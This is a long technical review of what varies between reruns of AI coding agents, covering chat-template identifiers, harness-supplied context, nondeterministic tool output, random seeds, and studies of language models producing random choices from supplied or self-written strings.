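By default, sub-agents run in the background, and their reports arrive in a later turn. If three work at once, the order of their reports may depend on how quickly each one finishes. That order could still vary even if the harness replaced every sub-agent identifier with a short alias.

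### Tool-call identifiers in chat templates

A tool call and its result share an identifier, which keeps them matched when several calls run at once. Only some published chat templates include this identifier in the model's input.

The template for Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral AI, includes each tool call's identifier in the text twice, once with the call and once with the result. It accepts only identifiers of exactly nine letters or digits. Serving software commonly generates these at random, which gives up to 54 bits of randomness per call. A later version of Mistral's message format, numbered 13 in the company's own library, omits the identifier from both places.

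Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 identifies each tool call by the tool's name and a counter. The identifier for the first call to a weather tool might be functions.get_weather:0, and the number goes up by one with each call in the conversation. The model writes the identifier as part of the call, and the template prints it again above the result. Two runs that make the same calls in the same order have the same identifiers, so the identifiers add no randomness.

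A harness can add randomness to the context without changing the template. Kimi's template prints whatever identifier the harness sends back with the history. If the harness replaces the model's counter with a random string for its own database, that string will appear in the model's context on the next step.

The gpt-oss template prints no identifiers, so a random identifier in the request does not appear in the text the template builds. The template labels each result with the tool's name and matches it to the most recent call. This works because the template allows only one call per message.

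Switching models can therefore change which details reach the model, even if the harness sends the same data. For example, the older Mistral model receives a random string for every call, while gpt-oss receives none.

For hosted models such as Claude, the provider's server does this conversion where users can't see it. The gpt-oss template suggests that OpenAI doesn't consider the identifier necessary, but its hosted models may use another format, especially when they make several calls at once.

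### Which details reach the model

The table lists the details above, with the events that change each one.

| Detail | Product | Does the model read it? | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path of the memory directory | Claude Code, standard prompt | Yes, in the system prompt by default | With a new user, machine or checkout |
| Saved notes from earlier sessions | Claude Code | Yes, up to 200 lines or 25 KB at the start | When Claude saves or edits notes |
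| Working directory, platform, shell, system version | Claude Code | Yes, at the start of the conversation | With a new folder or machine, a different shell or a system update |
| Git branch and recent commits | Claude Code, standard prompt | Yes | At the next session after a commit or branch change |
| File-change notes and hook output | Claude Code | Yes | During a session |
| Date and time zone | Codex, since February 2026 | Yes, precise to the day | Daily, or when the time zone changes |
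| Hash of the project folder's path | Gemini CLI, late 2025 | Yes | With a new project folder |
| Date | gpt-oss template | Yes, precise to the day | Daily |
| Date | Llama 3.1 template | Yes, precise to the day | Only if the application sets it |
| Request identifiers | Claude Code | No, unless it opens a saved transcript | Every request |
| Trace identifier | Claude Code with tracing on | Only if a command or file exposes it | With each new trace |
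| Session identifier | MCP over HTTP, 2025 versions | Only if the server prints it | Every new MCP session |
| Sub-agent identifier | Claude Code | Yes, except for Explore and Plan agents | Every new sub-agent |
| Workflow run identifier | Claude Code | Yes, in the tool result | Every workflow run |
| Tool-call identifier | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3 | Yes, usually random | Every call |
| Tool-call identifier | Kimi K2 | Yes, a counter | Every call, in a predictable order |
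| Tool-call identifier | gpt-oss | No | Every call |
| Tool-call identifier | Claude and OpenAI's hosted models | Not public | Every call |

### Checking a real request

A developer can settle many of these questions by recording what the harness sends. The message stream that the Agent SDK returns to the developer's program leaves out the system reminders. Anthropic recommends logging the requests themselves, either with the OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES setting or by sending them through a proxy the developer controls.

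When the request-logging setting is `1`, Claude Code cuts each logged request at 60 KB by default, a limit that requests in a long session can easily exceed. When the setting is `file:` followed by a folder name, Claude Code writes the full body of each request to a separate file in that folder. It also writes an index that links each successful response to its request, so a tester who finds a strange action in a transcript can open the request that led to it.

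A tester can isolate what the application adds by comparing only the first request of each new session across reruns. The model hasn't produced anything at that point, so every difference comes from the application or its surroundings.

The sessions should include a second machine, another user account and a run on the following day. Otherwise the system version, user name and date will look constant.

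The monitoring data includes the session, request and trace identifiers for each run, so the developer can search the logged messages for these exact strings. A match in a tool result shows that an identifier has passed from transport into the context, and the command just before it usually shows how. A match elsewhere in the request body is less conclusive, because the body also contains settings that the server may use without turning them into text.

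With an open-weight model, the developer can also run the logged messages through the chat template to see the exact text the model receives, including the identifiers.

Closed products don't allow this last step, and their logs have gaps. Claude Code removes the model's earlier reasoning from the logged requests, even though later steps may depend on it. Codex sends earlier reasoning back to OpenAI in encrypted form. When Codex compacts a long conversation, OpenAI's server returns another encrypted item, which Bolin describes as preserving the model's understanding of what came before. The developer can see that this item differs between runs, but can't read it to find out which earlier details it keeps.

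Developers can sometimes test indirectly whether tool-call identifiers are included in the text the model receives. If a provider accepts identifiers chosen by the caller, a developer can send the same conversation twice, first with short identifiers and then with much longer ones. If the reported number of input tokens rises, the identifiers are probably included. If it doesn't, the server may drop or shorten them, or leave them out of the count.

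The developer can also ask the model to copy the identifier of its last tool call. If the model reproduces long random strings correctly in repeated trials, it must be able to read them. Failure is much weaker evidence, since the provider may have trained the model not to repeat such text, or the model may be bad at copying long strings.

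## What files, tools and users add to the context

Most of the text in a long agent session arrives after the application has set up the context. *TraceDance* (2026), which builds tests of agents from recorded sessions, reports that Claude Code sessions ended with an average context of 62,309 tokens after about 52 tool calls. Users wrote an average of 5.8 messages per session, and user messages tend to be short. The median prompt in *ThoughtTrace* (2026), a dataset of chat conversations, was 13 tokens long. So most of an agent's context, apart from the system prompt and tool definitions, is probably file contents, command output and the model's own earlier text.

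The label on a message doesn't always show who wrote it. In sessions of another agent, OpenClaw, users wrote only 30.8% of the messages labelled as theirs, and the harness generated the rest.

*AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions from GitHub's cloud agent platform. Of the 28.5 million tool calls, 39.9% were file operations such as viewing, editing and searching, and 37.4% used the shell. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool. In these sessions, more than 45% of tool calls were shell commands, mostly for file and Git operations.

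Neither sample represents all agent use. Nearly all the GitHub sessions ran one agent, Copilot, on public repositories. SWE-chat includes only developers who chose to publish their logs. About 16% of its sessions came from the logging company's own repository, and it lacks sessions whose output the user abandoned. Still, both samples suggest looking for variation in the same few kinds of output.

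### The same command, run twice

Some details stay the same when a tester repeats a command in the same folder on the same machine, but change when the tester starts again from a fresh copy of the project. Cloud agents normally start from a fresh copy. On GitHub's platform, for example, each session runs in a new sandbox.

**Directory listings.** A plain listing contains only names. The long form adds each file's size, owner and modification time, usually to the minute. Listing the same files again gives the same times. But Git doesn't store modification times, so when a sandbox downloads a fresh copy of a repository, every file gets the time of the download. The model can then see from the long listing what time of day the download happened, even if the harness gives it only the date.

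**Commit logs.** Each entry has a 40-digit hash, an author, a date and a message. These stay the same in a fresh copy because they are part of the project's history. Only relative dates, such as "3 days ago", and commits the agent makes during the run can differ. The command `git stash`, which sets unfinished changes aside, also creates a commit. Git prints its hash when the agent restores the changes, and because the hash depends on the commit's creation time, it differs on every run.

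**Lock files.** A lock file records the exact version of every package a project uses, often with a hash of each download. The *pytest randomly* page on PyPI, Python's public package index, lists a SHA-256 hash for each of the two files in release 4.1.0 of the testing plugin. Everyone who installs that release gets files with the same hashes. A large project's lock file can contain hundreds of random-looking strings, but they add no entropy between runs until someone updates a package.

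Some projects contain logs of earlier agent sessions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) gathered 14,789 sessions from 1,441 repositories whose developers used SpecStory, a program that exports chats as timestamped text files into the project folder. An agent that searches the whole project can read those timestamps. The timestamps stay the same on a rerun from the same commit, but the logs accumulate as developers save more sessions.

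**Test runs.** A test runner typically ends with a line such as "12 passed in 0.53s". If the duration follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of a tenth of a second, the duration printed to the hundredth of a second carries about 5.4 bits of entropy. Some test runners also shuffle the tests and print a seed.

**Error traces.** A trace lists the files and line numbers a program passed through before it failed, and these stay the same as long as the code does. But when an error message includes a Python object with no readable form of its own, Python prints the object's memory address, such as 0x7f3a2c1d5e80. The address usually changes between runs because operating systems normally load programs at random positions in memory to make attacks harder.

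Error messages and server logs often include process numbers too. Linux assigns these in increasing order, so a second run on the same machine gets a higher number. Numbering starts from 1 in a new container, an isolated environment with its own files and processes. Two identical runs in new containers can therefore print the same number.

Programs often give temporary files random names to avoid overwriting existing ones. Python's standard library adds eight random characters from an alphabet of 37, which gives nearly 42 bits of randomness. The test runner pytest instead numbers its temporary folders in order, inside a folder named after the user.

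**Container host names.** Docker, a widely used program for running containers, by default sets the host name to the first 12 hexadecimal digits of the container's random identifier. These 48 bits stay the same until someone creates a new container. The name reaches the model if it appears in command output or a log line.

**Searches.** Searching project files finds the same matches each time, but their order can change. For example, ripgrep searches several files at once by default and prints matches from whichever it finishes first. Web search results vary much more, and can have new dates, a different order, or URLs with parameters that identify the visit. *Grounded Scaling* (2026) notes that web pages and responses from online services change between runs even in standard agent benchmarks, and that live websites add personalisation and A/B tests. An agent that opens a website without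 its earlier cookies may therefore be assigned to a different test group and read a different page.

**Compiled programs.** Building a program twice from the same source can produce two different files. *Nix* (2026), a paper on a software-building tool, lists several causes, including embedded build times, folder paths and user IDs in archives. Parallel work is another cause, because tasks can finish in a different order on a different processor, and the resulting file may record that order. If the files differ, any checksum of them that the agent prints will differ too.

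| Detail | Same machine and files | Fresh copy in a new container |
|---|---|---|
| Modification times | Same | Usually the time of the copy |
| Hashes of existing commits | Same | Same |
| Hash of a stash or new commit | New | New |
| Package hashes in a lock file | Same | Same |
| Test duration | Usually new | Usually new |
| Shuffle seed from a test runner | New unless the tester fixes it | New unless the tester fixes it |
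| File and line number in a trace | Same | Same, though the folder path may differ |
| Memory address | Usually new | Usually new |
| Process number | New | May repeat |
| Random temporary file name | New | New |
| Default Docker host name | Same | New |
| Order of matches in a parallel search | Can change | Can change |
| Web search results | Can change | Can change |

### Recorded runs that could not be replayed

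*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) gives a rough idea of how often such details matter. The researchers reran the commands from 94 recorded agent runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs from public projects. After they normalised the output by rules fixed in advance, the new output matched the old exactly in 70 of the runs.

The other 24 runs printed values that the rules did not cover, such as random tokens, the output of `git stash` and data in an order that depends on hashing. Python, for example, normally uses a new random value for hashing text each time it starts, so a program can print the same set of words in a different order. The researchers dropped these runs instead of patching them, because continuing from a state that differed from the recorded one would have meant measuring a different history.

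The 74% success rate would presumably have been lower without normalisation. Runs cut short by a limit replayed best, probably because they seldom reached the commands that print changing values. The rate also comes from a benchmark, where tasks and environments are unusually stable, so a developer's own sessions, with live services and longer histories, may be harder to replay.

Some studies of agent consistency exclude this kind of variation by design. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) used ten simulated tools, including a calendar and a weather service, that always returned the same output for the same input. This isolates the randomness in the model's output but doesn't show how much the agents would vary between runs with real tools. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) argues that rerunning an agent that uses a live clock, file system or search index repeats the same experiment only if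 the tester fixes or replays those inputs.

The GitHub dataset includes the result of every tool call, which makes it a good place to look for changing values on a large scale. But a task's sessions aren't reruns, because the later ones handle new requests, such as a reviewer's comment on the first attempt, and the files have usually changed by then. Richards and colleagues count tool calls by type but don't categorize the values inside the results. A researcher could search for commands that the agent ran twice within a session without editing anything in between, though agents probably have little reason to repeat most commands that way.

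### What varies in a line of software log

Agents often read log files to find out why a program failed. Engineers studied the changing parts of logs long before agents read them, because log-analysis programs have to match lines that report the same kind of event. These programs separate the fixed words in a line, called a template, from the variables filled in by the program that wrote the log.

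Li, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Did We Miss Something Important?*, sorted these variables by hand into ten categories. They used 16 public sets of 2,000 log lines each, from systems including Linux, Windows, Android, the Apache web server and the data-processing program Hadoop. The lines followed 1,363 templates, 992 of which contained at least one variable. Two of the researchers categorized all 2,188 variables independently. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

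| Category | Variables | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Object identifier, such as a session or user ID | 739 | 33.8% |
| Location, such as a path, web address or IP address | 419 | 19.1% |
| Amount, such as a number of errors | 340 | 15.5% |
| Object name, such as a task or domain name | 255 | 11.7% |
| Computing resources, such as free memory | 143 | 6.5% |
| Time or duration of an action | 137 | 6.3% |
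| Status code | 93 | 4.3% |
| Other parameters | 28 | 1.3% |
| Type of an object or action | 27 | 1.2% |
| State of a switch | 7 | 0.3% |

Identifiers and locations make up just over half the variables. The low share for times is misleading because the count leaves out log line headers, where programs usually print the timestamp.

The shares also don't measure how often a reader sees each kind of variable. Li and colleagues counted variables per template, so a variable in a message that appears a thousand times counts the same as one in a message that appears once. The Mac logs supplied 595 of the 2,188 variables and the Apache logs only 8.

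The categories also don't separate values that change on every run from values that stay the same. A session ID and a user ID are both object identifiers, but the user ID may last for years. Some identifiers also contain a time. One of the study's examples is a Hadoop log line about attempt 1445144423722. That number probably includes a clock reading, because it falls on 18 October 2015 when read as milliseconds since the start of 1970.

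A tester can use the ten categories as a checklist for their own logs, but can't use them to calculate bits of randomness. The sample also contains no output from test runners or package managers, which coding agents read often. Many of the variables can help someone diagnose a fault. Li and colleagues surveyed 22 engineers and managers at Microsoft, and 19 considered object identifiers important at least some of the time.

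### Seeds in source code

Programs that use random numbers often set a seed so that they produce the same sequence each time. The seed is written in the source code and stays the same until someone edits the file, so it adds no entropy between reruns.

Many projects use the same random seed. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 public programs submitted to competitions on Kaggle, a machine-learning website. Of these, 25,300 set a seed, and 62% of those used 42 at least once. The number is a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. It was popular before ChatGPT appeared, but its share rose faster afterward, reaching 91.9% of seeded submissions in May 2026.

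If each of those submissions contained a single seed, the min-entropy would be about 0.12 bits for that month and still under 0.7 bits across the whole sample. The true figures may differ somewhat, because a program can set several seeds.

Burtch attributes part of the increase to AI assistants. He trained a classifier to recognise comments written by language models. Submissions with more model-like comments were more likely to use 42, even when he compared submissions by the same person and allowed for differences between competitions. So when a coding agent reads 42 in a file, the number may have come from a model.

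Burtch also sampled 303,101 Python files from GitHub repositories that used common machine-learning or scientific libraries. Only 2.7% set a seed, so most files an agent opens in such projects will not contain one. Among the files that did, the monthly share using 42 passed 70% in early 2026. He dated each file by the month its repository was created, which makes this trend less precise than the one for Kaggle.

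Earlier counts found similar habits, though the most common seeds differed. R-bloggers' *What are the most common RNG seeds used in R scripts* reports that 1 was the most common of 187 seeds from prominent developers who use the statistics language R. *Random Number Generators and Seeding for Differential Privacy* (2023) cites several counts in which 0, 1, 42 and 1234 dominate. These samples all come from published code and don't show which files agents opened.

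Seeds that software draws look very different from seeds that people choose. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) examined the seeds stored with images on CivitAI, a site for sharing AI-generated pictures. The largest group lay between 2^29 and 2^32, where most numbers from a 32-bit random generator fall. A smaller group lay between 0 and 512, which the researchers interpreted as hand-picked. Even if all 513 values were equally common, such a seed would carry only about 9 bits of randomness.

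A program that doesn't set a random seed can print different results on each run. R, for instance, normally seeds its random number generator from the current time and the process ID at the start of a session. If an agent runs an R script that prints the average of random samples without setting a seed, the last few digits of that average can vary between runs, even though neither the time nor the process ID appears in the output.

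### Seeds that test runners print

The plugin pytest-randomly shuffles the order of a project's tests to reveal tests that pass only when another test has run first. It normally picks a new seed for each test run and prints it near the top of the output so a programmer can repeat a failure. The documentation gives the example `Using --randomly-seed=1553614239`.

According to the documentation for an older version on PyPI, the default seed was the clock time at the start of the run. The number in the example fits this, since it corresponds to 15:30:39 UTC on 26 March 2019 when read as seconds since the start of 1970. With such a version, a model that has been told only the date can learn the exact time from the test output. A seed drawn at random from all 32-bit numbers would provide 32 bits of randomness, about twice as much as the time of day to the second.

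Deleting the line with the seed would leave some variation. The plugin uses the seed to order the tests, and that order is visible if the output lists each test by name. It also derives a seed for each test from the same number. The test's seed controls any random data the test creates, so a failure message that includes this data can differ between runs.

A tester can fix the seed with `--randomly-seed=1234`, which makes the test order and the random data repeatable, but the durations will still vary.

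### User names

An agent can see user names in command output. A long-format directory listing shows each file's owner, a commit log shows authors, and an error trace can include the path of a home folder. File owners and home folders depend on the machine, while commit authors are part of the project's history and stay the same wherever the agent runs.

Little public data exists on how often each name occurs in agent contexts, partly because researchers remove names to protect privacy. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) provides data on 4,265 Claude Code and Codex sessions from 43 developers but replaces every user identifier with a pseudonym. The data can still show how unevenly the developers used the agents. With 43 people, the name has at most 5.4 bits of entropy, and less if a few of them ran most of the sessions. Statistics on first names can't replace the missing data, because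 companies have their own rules for account names and many agents run under automated accounts.

The GitHub dataset keeps login names and has records for 857,428 accounts. A login name would carry 19.7 bits if every account were equally likely to appear. The actual figure is lower because some developers use agents far more than others, and the records include organisations, bots and people who only commented on an agent's work.

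Another name field in the same dataset hardly varies. GitHub records which account ran each agent session, and in 98.8% of 554,496 recorded runs it was copilot-swe-agent, which gives the field a min-entropy of 0.017 bits. How much variation a name provides depends on which name the model reads. A cloud agent whose home folder belongs to a standard account may still find the developer's login in an issue or a commit.

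### Lengths of messages and documents

A harness can delete a timestamp or host name and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Length, however, is a property of the whole text, so a developer can change it only by adding, removing or rewriting content. If a user pastes in a 9,412-character contract, cutting it to 9,000 characters might remove the clause the user asked about.

Small differences in length can still be incidental. A user who types "please" or ends with a blank line wants the same result as one who doesn't. The wording also varies in such cases, so the length adds no entropy of its own.

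In public chat logs, most messages are short and a few are extremely long. *WildChat* (2024) collected a million conversations by offering free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to share their transcripts. *PromptPrint* (2026) sampled 20,680 of those users' prompts, 20 from each of 1,034 people. The median length was 98 characters, the mean 187 and the standard deviation 312. A standard deviation larger than the mean rules out a bell curve, because lengths can't be negative.

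Prompt length in this sample has a mean of 187, so its Shannon entropy is at most 9.0 bits. That is the entropy of the geometric distribution, which has the highest entropy of any distribution over non-negative whole numbers with that mean. A very long prompt may still have a length that no other prompt shares.

Prompt lengths are quite different in other collections. *CASTILLO* (2025) reports a median of about 65 tokens in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that ChatGPT users made public. That is five times the median in ThoughtTrace, and the longest ShareGPT prompt had 161,306 tokens. Nearly 60% of WildChat conversations were under 1,000 tokens, compared with over 90% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection. *BurstGPT* (2024) also found that short requests were the most common. People who share their chats or accept free access in exchange for them may write differently from a company's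 customers, so a developer would get a better estimate from the product's own logs.

In agent sessions, tool results matter more than typed messages. Zhu and colleagues found that in Claude Code the context grew in 99.6% of steps, by an average of 1,719 tokens. By the same reasoning as for prompts, the amount of growth at a step, compared across all such steps, carries at most about 12.2 bits. The figure combines different tasks, and the growth includes the model's own output as well as tool results.

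Variation between reruns of one task is harder to find in the data. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of messages and tool results but kept their character counts, so other researchers can study the distribution of lengths but can't tell whether two results came from the same command. Between reruns, a tool result often changes length because a value in it changed. A test run that takes 10.02 seconds instead of 9.98 adds one character, and a process number that passes 9,999 adds another. Replacing each of these values with a fixed placeholder removes both the variation in the value and the resulting change in length.

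## Experiments on turning a given string into a choice

A long random identifier in the context may have no effect on what the model does. It acts as a seed only if it enters a calculation that determines the model's choice. The model can do that calculation in its written reasoning, or it may have learned in training to let such values influence its output.

Researchers have had models turn a random string or number into a choice for harmless purposes, such as spreading the right answers of a quiz evenly over A to D or getting more varied stories. Some supply the string or number, and others tell the model to write a random string of its own. In both cases the model is told to base its choice on the string or number. Nobody gives that instruction for a file hash or timestamp that happens to be in the context, so success with a supplied string shows that a model can do the calculation, but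 not that it would do so with such a hash unprompted.

### Random choices with nothing to start from

In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gu, De and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, first asked models for random values without giving them a string to use. In one prompt, they asked for a digit from 0 to 9, with each equally likely. They sent each prompt 1,024 times in separate calls, so the model never saw its earlier answers. They calculated a p-value, which is the chance that truly random draws from the requested distribution would differ from it at least as much as the model's answers did. A p-value under 0.05 usually counts as a failure.

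The four models in the main comparison failed every test by a wide margin. On the digits, the highest p-value was about 10^−235. Across all the tests, the highest was about 10^−42, from Gemini 3.0 Pro when it was asked for numbers from a bell curve.

The models' reasoning described the requested distributions correctly, but their answers favoured a few values, such as 7 and 42. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it had to pick a number from 1 to 100. 42 is also the most common seed in published code. Raising the temperature spread the answers somewhat but never enough to pass.

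Some of this bias may come from the later stages of training. OLMo3-7B-Think, an open-weight reasoning model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69% when it had to answer at once. The base model, from before those stages, gave no digit more than 14%. The reasoning model's answer has about 0.5 bits of min-entropy and the base model's has 2.9, compared with 3.3 for an even choice.

The bias matters when someone can exploit it. Gu and colleagues told models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. An attacker who knows the guard's habits succeeds 75% of the time if the guard chooses evenly. The success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, because each model almost never inspected one of the servers.

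### Converting a supplied number

The results changed when the prompt began with a random number between 0 and 1. In one example, the number was 0.639 and the task was to pick one of seven colours. Qwen3-32B divided the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts and found that the number fell in the fifth, which stood for purple. It then checked this by multiplying 0.639 by 7 and dropping the fraction, which gives 4, and colour 4 is also purple when counting from zero.

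This experiment tests a number that the prompt introduces as random and that has no other use in the task.

Gu and colleagues ran the test on six sizes of Qwen3, measured in billions of parameters (B).

| Target | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0 to 9, evenly | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Bell curve | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |

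The four largest models all had a p-value of 0.23 on the digits, probably because they received the same numbers and converted nearly all of them correctly. If so, the p-value reflects the slight unevenness of those numbers and not the models.

A model can also use a single number to make two choices. Gemini 3.0 Pro had to draw from a mixture in which 40% of values come from one bell curve and 60% from another, centred on 5. Given 0.639, it chose the second curve because the number was above 0.4. It then rescaled the interval from 0.4 to 1 to run from 0 to 1, which turned 0.639 into 0.399, and used that to pick the value 4.49 from the curve. Over repeated calls, its answers matched the mixture well.

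### Where longer calculations fail

Gu and colleagues warn that conversions may fail as they become more complex. The failure they measured was in a related test, which gave the model a seed and the code of a small random-number generator and asked it to work out the output without running the code. The generator multiplies the seed by 1,103,515,245, adds 12,345 and keeps the remainder after division by 2^31. Each seed was the call number plus a constant, such as 1,746, so a simple counter was enough to produce varied results.

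Picking a digit from 0 to 9 takes one run of the generator, and Gemini 2.5 Pro got the exact answer 94.3% of the time, compared with 92.6% for Qwen3-4B and 21.3% for Qwen3-1.7B. Drawing a value from a bell curve takes two runs, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell below 5%.

The models made mistakes on the second multiplication. The first starts from a small seed and gives a product of about 13 digits. The remainder from that product is the input to the second, which can produce 18 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from 2025, so current models may well get further.

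A model that can run code does not have to do the arithmetic itself, but the code still needs a seed. When Gemini models could run Python, they called its random-number function, yet their answers remained lopsided. The researchers suspect that the environment gave the function the same seed each time. When the prompt also told the models to use the current time as the seed, Gemini 3.0 Pro did so and its answers became close to even, while the 2.5 models did not always comply. The time never had to appear in the context in this test, so an agent that can run code can still get the time even if its harness strips every timestamp.

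Gu and colleagues also asked models to produce a seed before following the generator's code. The models favoured certain seeds, and the results were again biased.

### Strings that the model writes itself

A model might do better if it wrote a long string instead of a single number. Misaki and Akiba tested this at the Japanese AI company Sakana AI in *String Seed of Thought* (2025). In their system prompt, they tell the model to write a complex random string, work out a way to base the choice on all of it, and then answer. The comparison prompt also includes an instruction to reason carefully but doesn't mention a string.

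Token sampling picks the string's characters, so the context doesn't need to contain a random value beforehand. A tester who replays an identical context will normally get a new string, and fixing or stripping incidental details doesn't remove this variation. However, the string and the calculation both appear in the model's output in these experiments, so a tester can read them.

In the most common calculation, the model added up the numbers that computers use to store the characters and kept the remainder after division. For example, if a coin should land heads 30% of the time, the model can divide by 10 and let remainders of 0 to 2 mean heads and 3 to 9 mean tails. If the string begins "k7Q", the codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243, so the remainder is 3 and the answer is tails. For uneven targets like this one, DeepSeek-R1 often used a more elaborate method that also depends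 on the order of the characters.

To score the answers, Misaki and Akiba used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far the observed shares are from the target by comparing both with their average. If option *i* has target probability *pᵢ* and observed share *qᵢ*, and *mᵢ* is the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ*/*mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *qᵢ* ln(*qᵢ*/*mᵢ*)

The result is 0 for a perfect match and at most ln 2, or about 693 thousandths. For a coin that should land heads 30% of the time but always lands tails, the averages are 0.15 for heads and 0.85 for tails, and the formula gives 117.28 thousandths.

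That was exactly gpt-4o's score with the comparison prompt. The score was the same in all ten runs of 100 calls, so the model must have answered tails all 1,000 times. With the string, its score fell to 9.59. The table gives the average scores in thousandths.

| Model | Fair coin, no string | Fair coin, with string | 30/70 coin, no string | 30/70 coin, with string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.97 | 2.91 | 111.45 | 3.54 |
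| gpt-4o | 15.56 | 4.41 | 117.28 | 9.59 |
| o4-mini-high | 3.30 | 0.94 | 86.12 | 13.13 |
| QwQ-32B | 2.43 | 3.39 | 109.51 | 2.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 36.09 | 3.03 | 69.58 | 1.51 |

Even a perfect source rarely scores 0, since 100 fair tosses seldom give exactly 50 heads. An ordinary random-number generator scored 1.85 on the fair coin and 1.93 on the uneven one. Gpt-4o improved greatly with the string, but its share of heads still missed the target by 10.8 percentage points on average, compared with 4.0 for the generator.

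QwQ-32B got worse on the fair coin, from 2.43 to 3.39. It had started close to the generator's score, so it had little room to improve. The increase may also be chance, since the standard deviation between repeats was nearly 5. On the uneven coin, it improved from 109.51 to 2.47.

Misaki and Akiba also compared strings that DeepSeek-R1 wrote itself with strings supplied in the prompt, using lists of 2 to 64 words. Supplying a new random string in each prompt also improved the choices, but the self-written strings did better when one word was supposed to come up more often than the others. The researchers think the model writes strings of a length and type that it can use easily.

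The method also made open-ended answers more varied. On NoveltyBench, a test that asks each question several times and counts the meaningfully different answers, DeepSeek-R1 gave 4.70 different answers out of eight with the comparison prompt and 6.19 with the string. Rewording the question gave 5.63, and a higher temperature gave 5.57.

Another experiment used temperature 0, which removes nearly all the randomness from token sampling. A model wrote 100 strings in sequence, with its earlier strings in the prompt, and the strings became more complex when it reasoned for longer. Greater complexity doesn't mean greater entropy, though, because the model would write much the same 100 strings if the whole sequence were rerun at temperature 0.

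### How biased the strings are

The strings don't have to be perfectly random for the method to work. Suppose a model prefers characters with odd codes and picks them 60% of the time. A two-way choice based on one character would split 60 to 40, but the sum of three independent characters is odd 50.4% of the time. In general, if each of *n* characters is a distance *d* from even and the model chooses among *M* options by adding and taking the remainder, the result is within

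½ √(*M* − 1) × (2*d*)^*n*

of even. This simplified form of Misaki and Akiba's result assumes that *M* is prime and the characters are independent. A second proof, based on the leftover hash lemma, allows each character to depend on the ones before it.

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, measured how biased such strings are. They collected 1,000 strings from each of six models, which were asked for 16 random characters from the 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard. All six models failed a test of whether they used the characters equally often. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 94 of the 95 characters at least once, Claude Opus 4.6 used 68, and Kimi-K2.5 used only 29.

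A string drawn from a small alphabet can still have enough entropy. If a model used 29 characters equally often and independently, a 16-character string would carry 78 bits, far more than any of these choices needs. Repetition across strings is a more serious problem, because characters that never change add no entropy. In another of the paper's tests, Qwen3.5-27B kept starting its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". A model that uses only the start of such a string will make the same choice every time. Misaki and Akiba report a failure of this kind in QwQ-32B.

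Guo and colleagues propose that the model write two strings, shuffle each and compare them character by character. The model writes 1 where the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. If the shuffled strings begin "k7Q" and "a9Z", the first three digits are 1, 0, 0. Strings of 16 characters produce a binary number with 65,536 possible values. The model scales this number to between 0 and 1, then converts it into a choice as it would a supplied number.

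The comparison removes much of the bias because both strings share it. If a model is fond of "#", that character is as likely to appear in the first string as in the second. Ties count as 0, so

P(1) = ½ (1 − P(tie))

If a model uses 29 characters equally often, the probability of a 1 is 48.3%. This holds only if the two strings are independent, which is hard to guarantee when a model writes one right after the other.

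The researchers tested five models on five continuous distributions and measured error as the largest gap between the observed and intended cumulative shares. Using two strings gave the smallest error in 24 of the 25 combinations of model and distribution. For Claude Opus 4.6 and the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, the error was 0.717 when the model named a number without a string, 0.241 with one string and 0.141 with two. The limit at the 5% significance level for samples of this size is 0.096, and the average error with two strings was below it in 12 of the 25 combinations.

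The comparison is a little unfair to the single-string method, which Misaki and Akiba designed mainly for choosing from a list. But that method also fell short on a task of that kind, writing medical quiz questions with the right answers spread evenly over A to D. Qwen3.5-9B put the right answer at C 63.9% of the time without a string and 37.6% of the time with one. With two strings, each letter was the right answer between 24% and 27% of the time.

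Most of the remaining error came from the strings rather than the arithmetic. In 20 of the 25 cases, the error hardly changed after the model had compared the two strings. When a program supplied the strings instead, the error fell further. But DeepSeek-R1 had done better with its own strings on uneven word lists, so neither source is best for every model and task.

### Training with arbitrary prefixes

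In all the experiments with strings so far, the prompt tells the model what the random value is for. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) instead trained models to vary their output with an arbitrary prefix, by starting each training example with a random string unrelated to the rest of the example. They call this method seed-conditioning.

The tasks were small artificial puzzles that require planning. In one, the model learns a network of parents and children from examples that each list two children and then the parent they share. It then has to produce new combinations. Listing the parent last makes this harder, because the model must choose a parent before it writes the first child. The researchers compare this to writing a pun such as "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers", where the author needs to have the last word in mind from the start.

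A model's score is the share of its outputs that are valid, not in the training data and different from one another. If 700 of 1,000 outputs are valid and new, but only 400 of those are distinct, the score is 0.4.

Models trained with prefixes produced varied, original answers even under greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token and adds no randomness, so the variety had to come from the prefix. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the method worked about as well as ordinary token sampling, and better in some conditions. They suspect that the prefix lets the model select one plan at the start. Without it, the model has to process many possible plans at once to give each first token the right probability.

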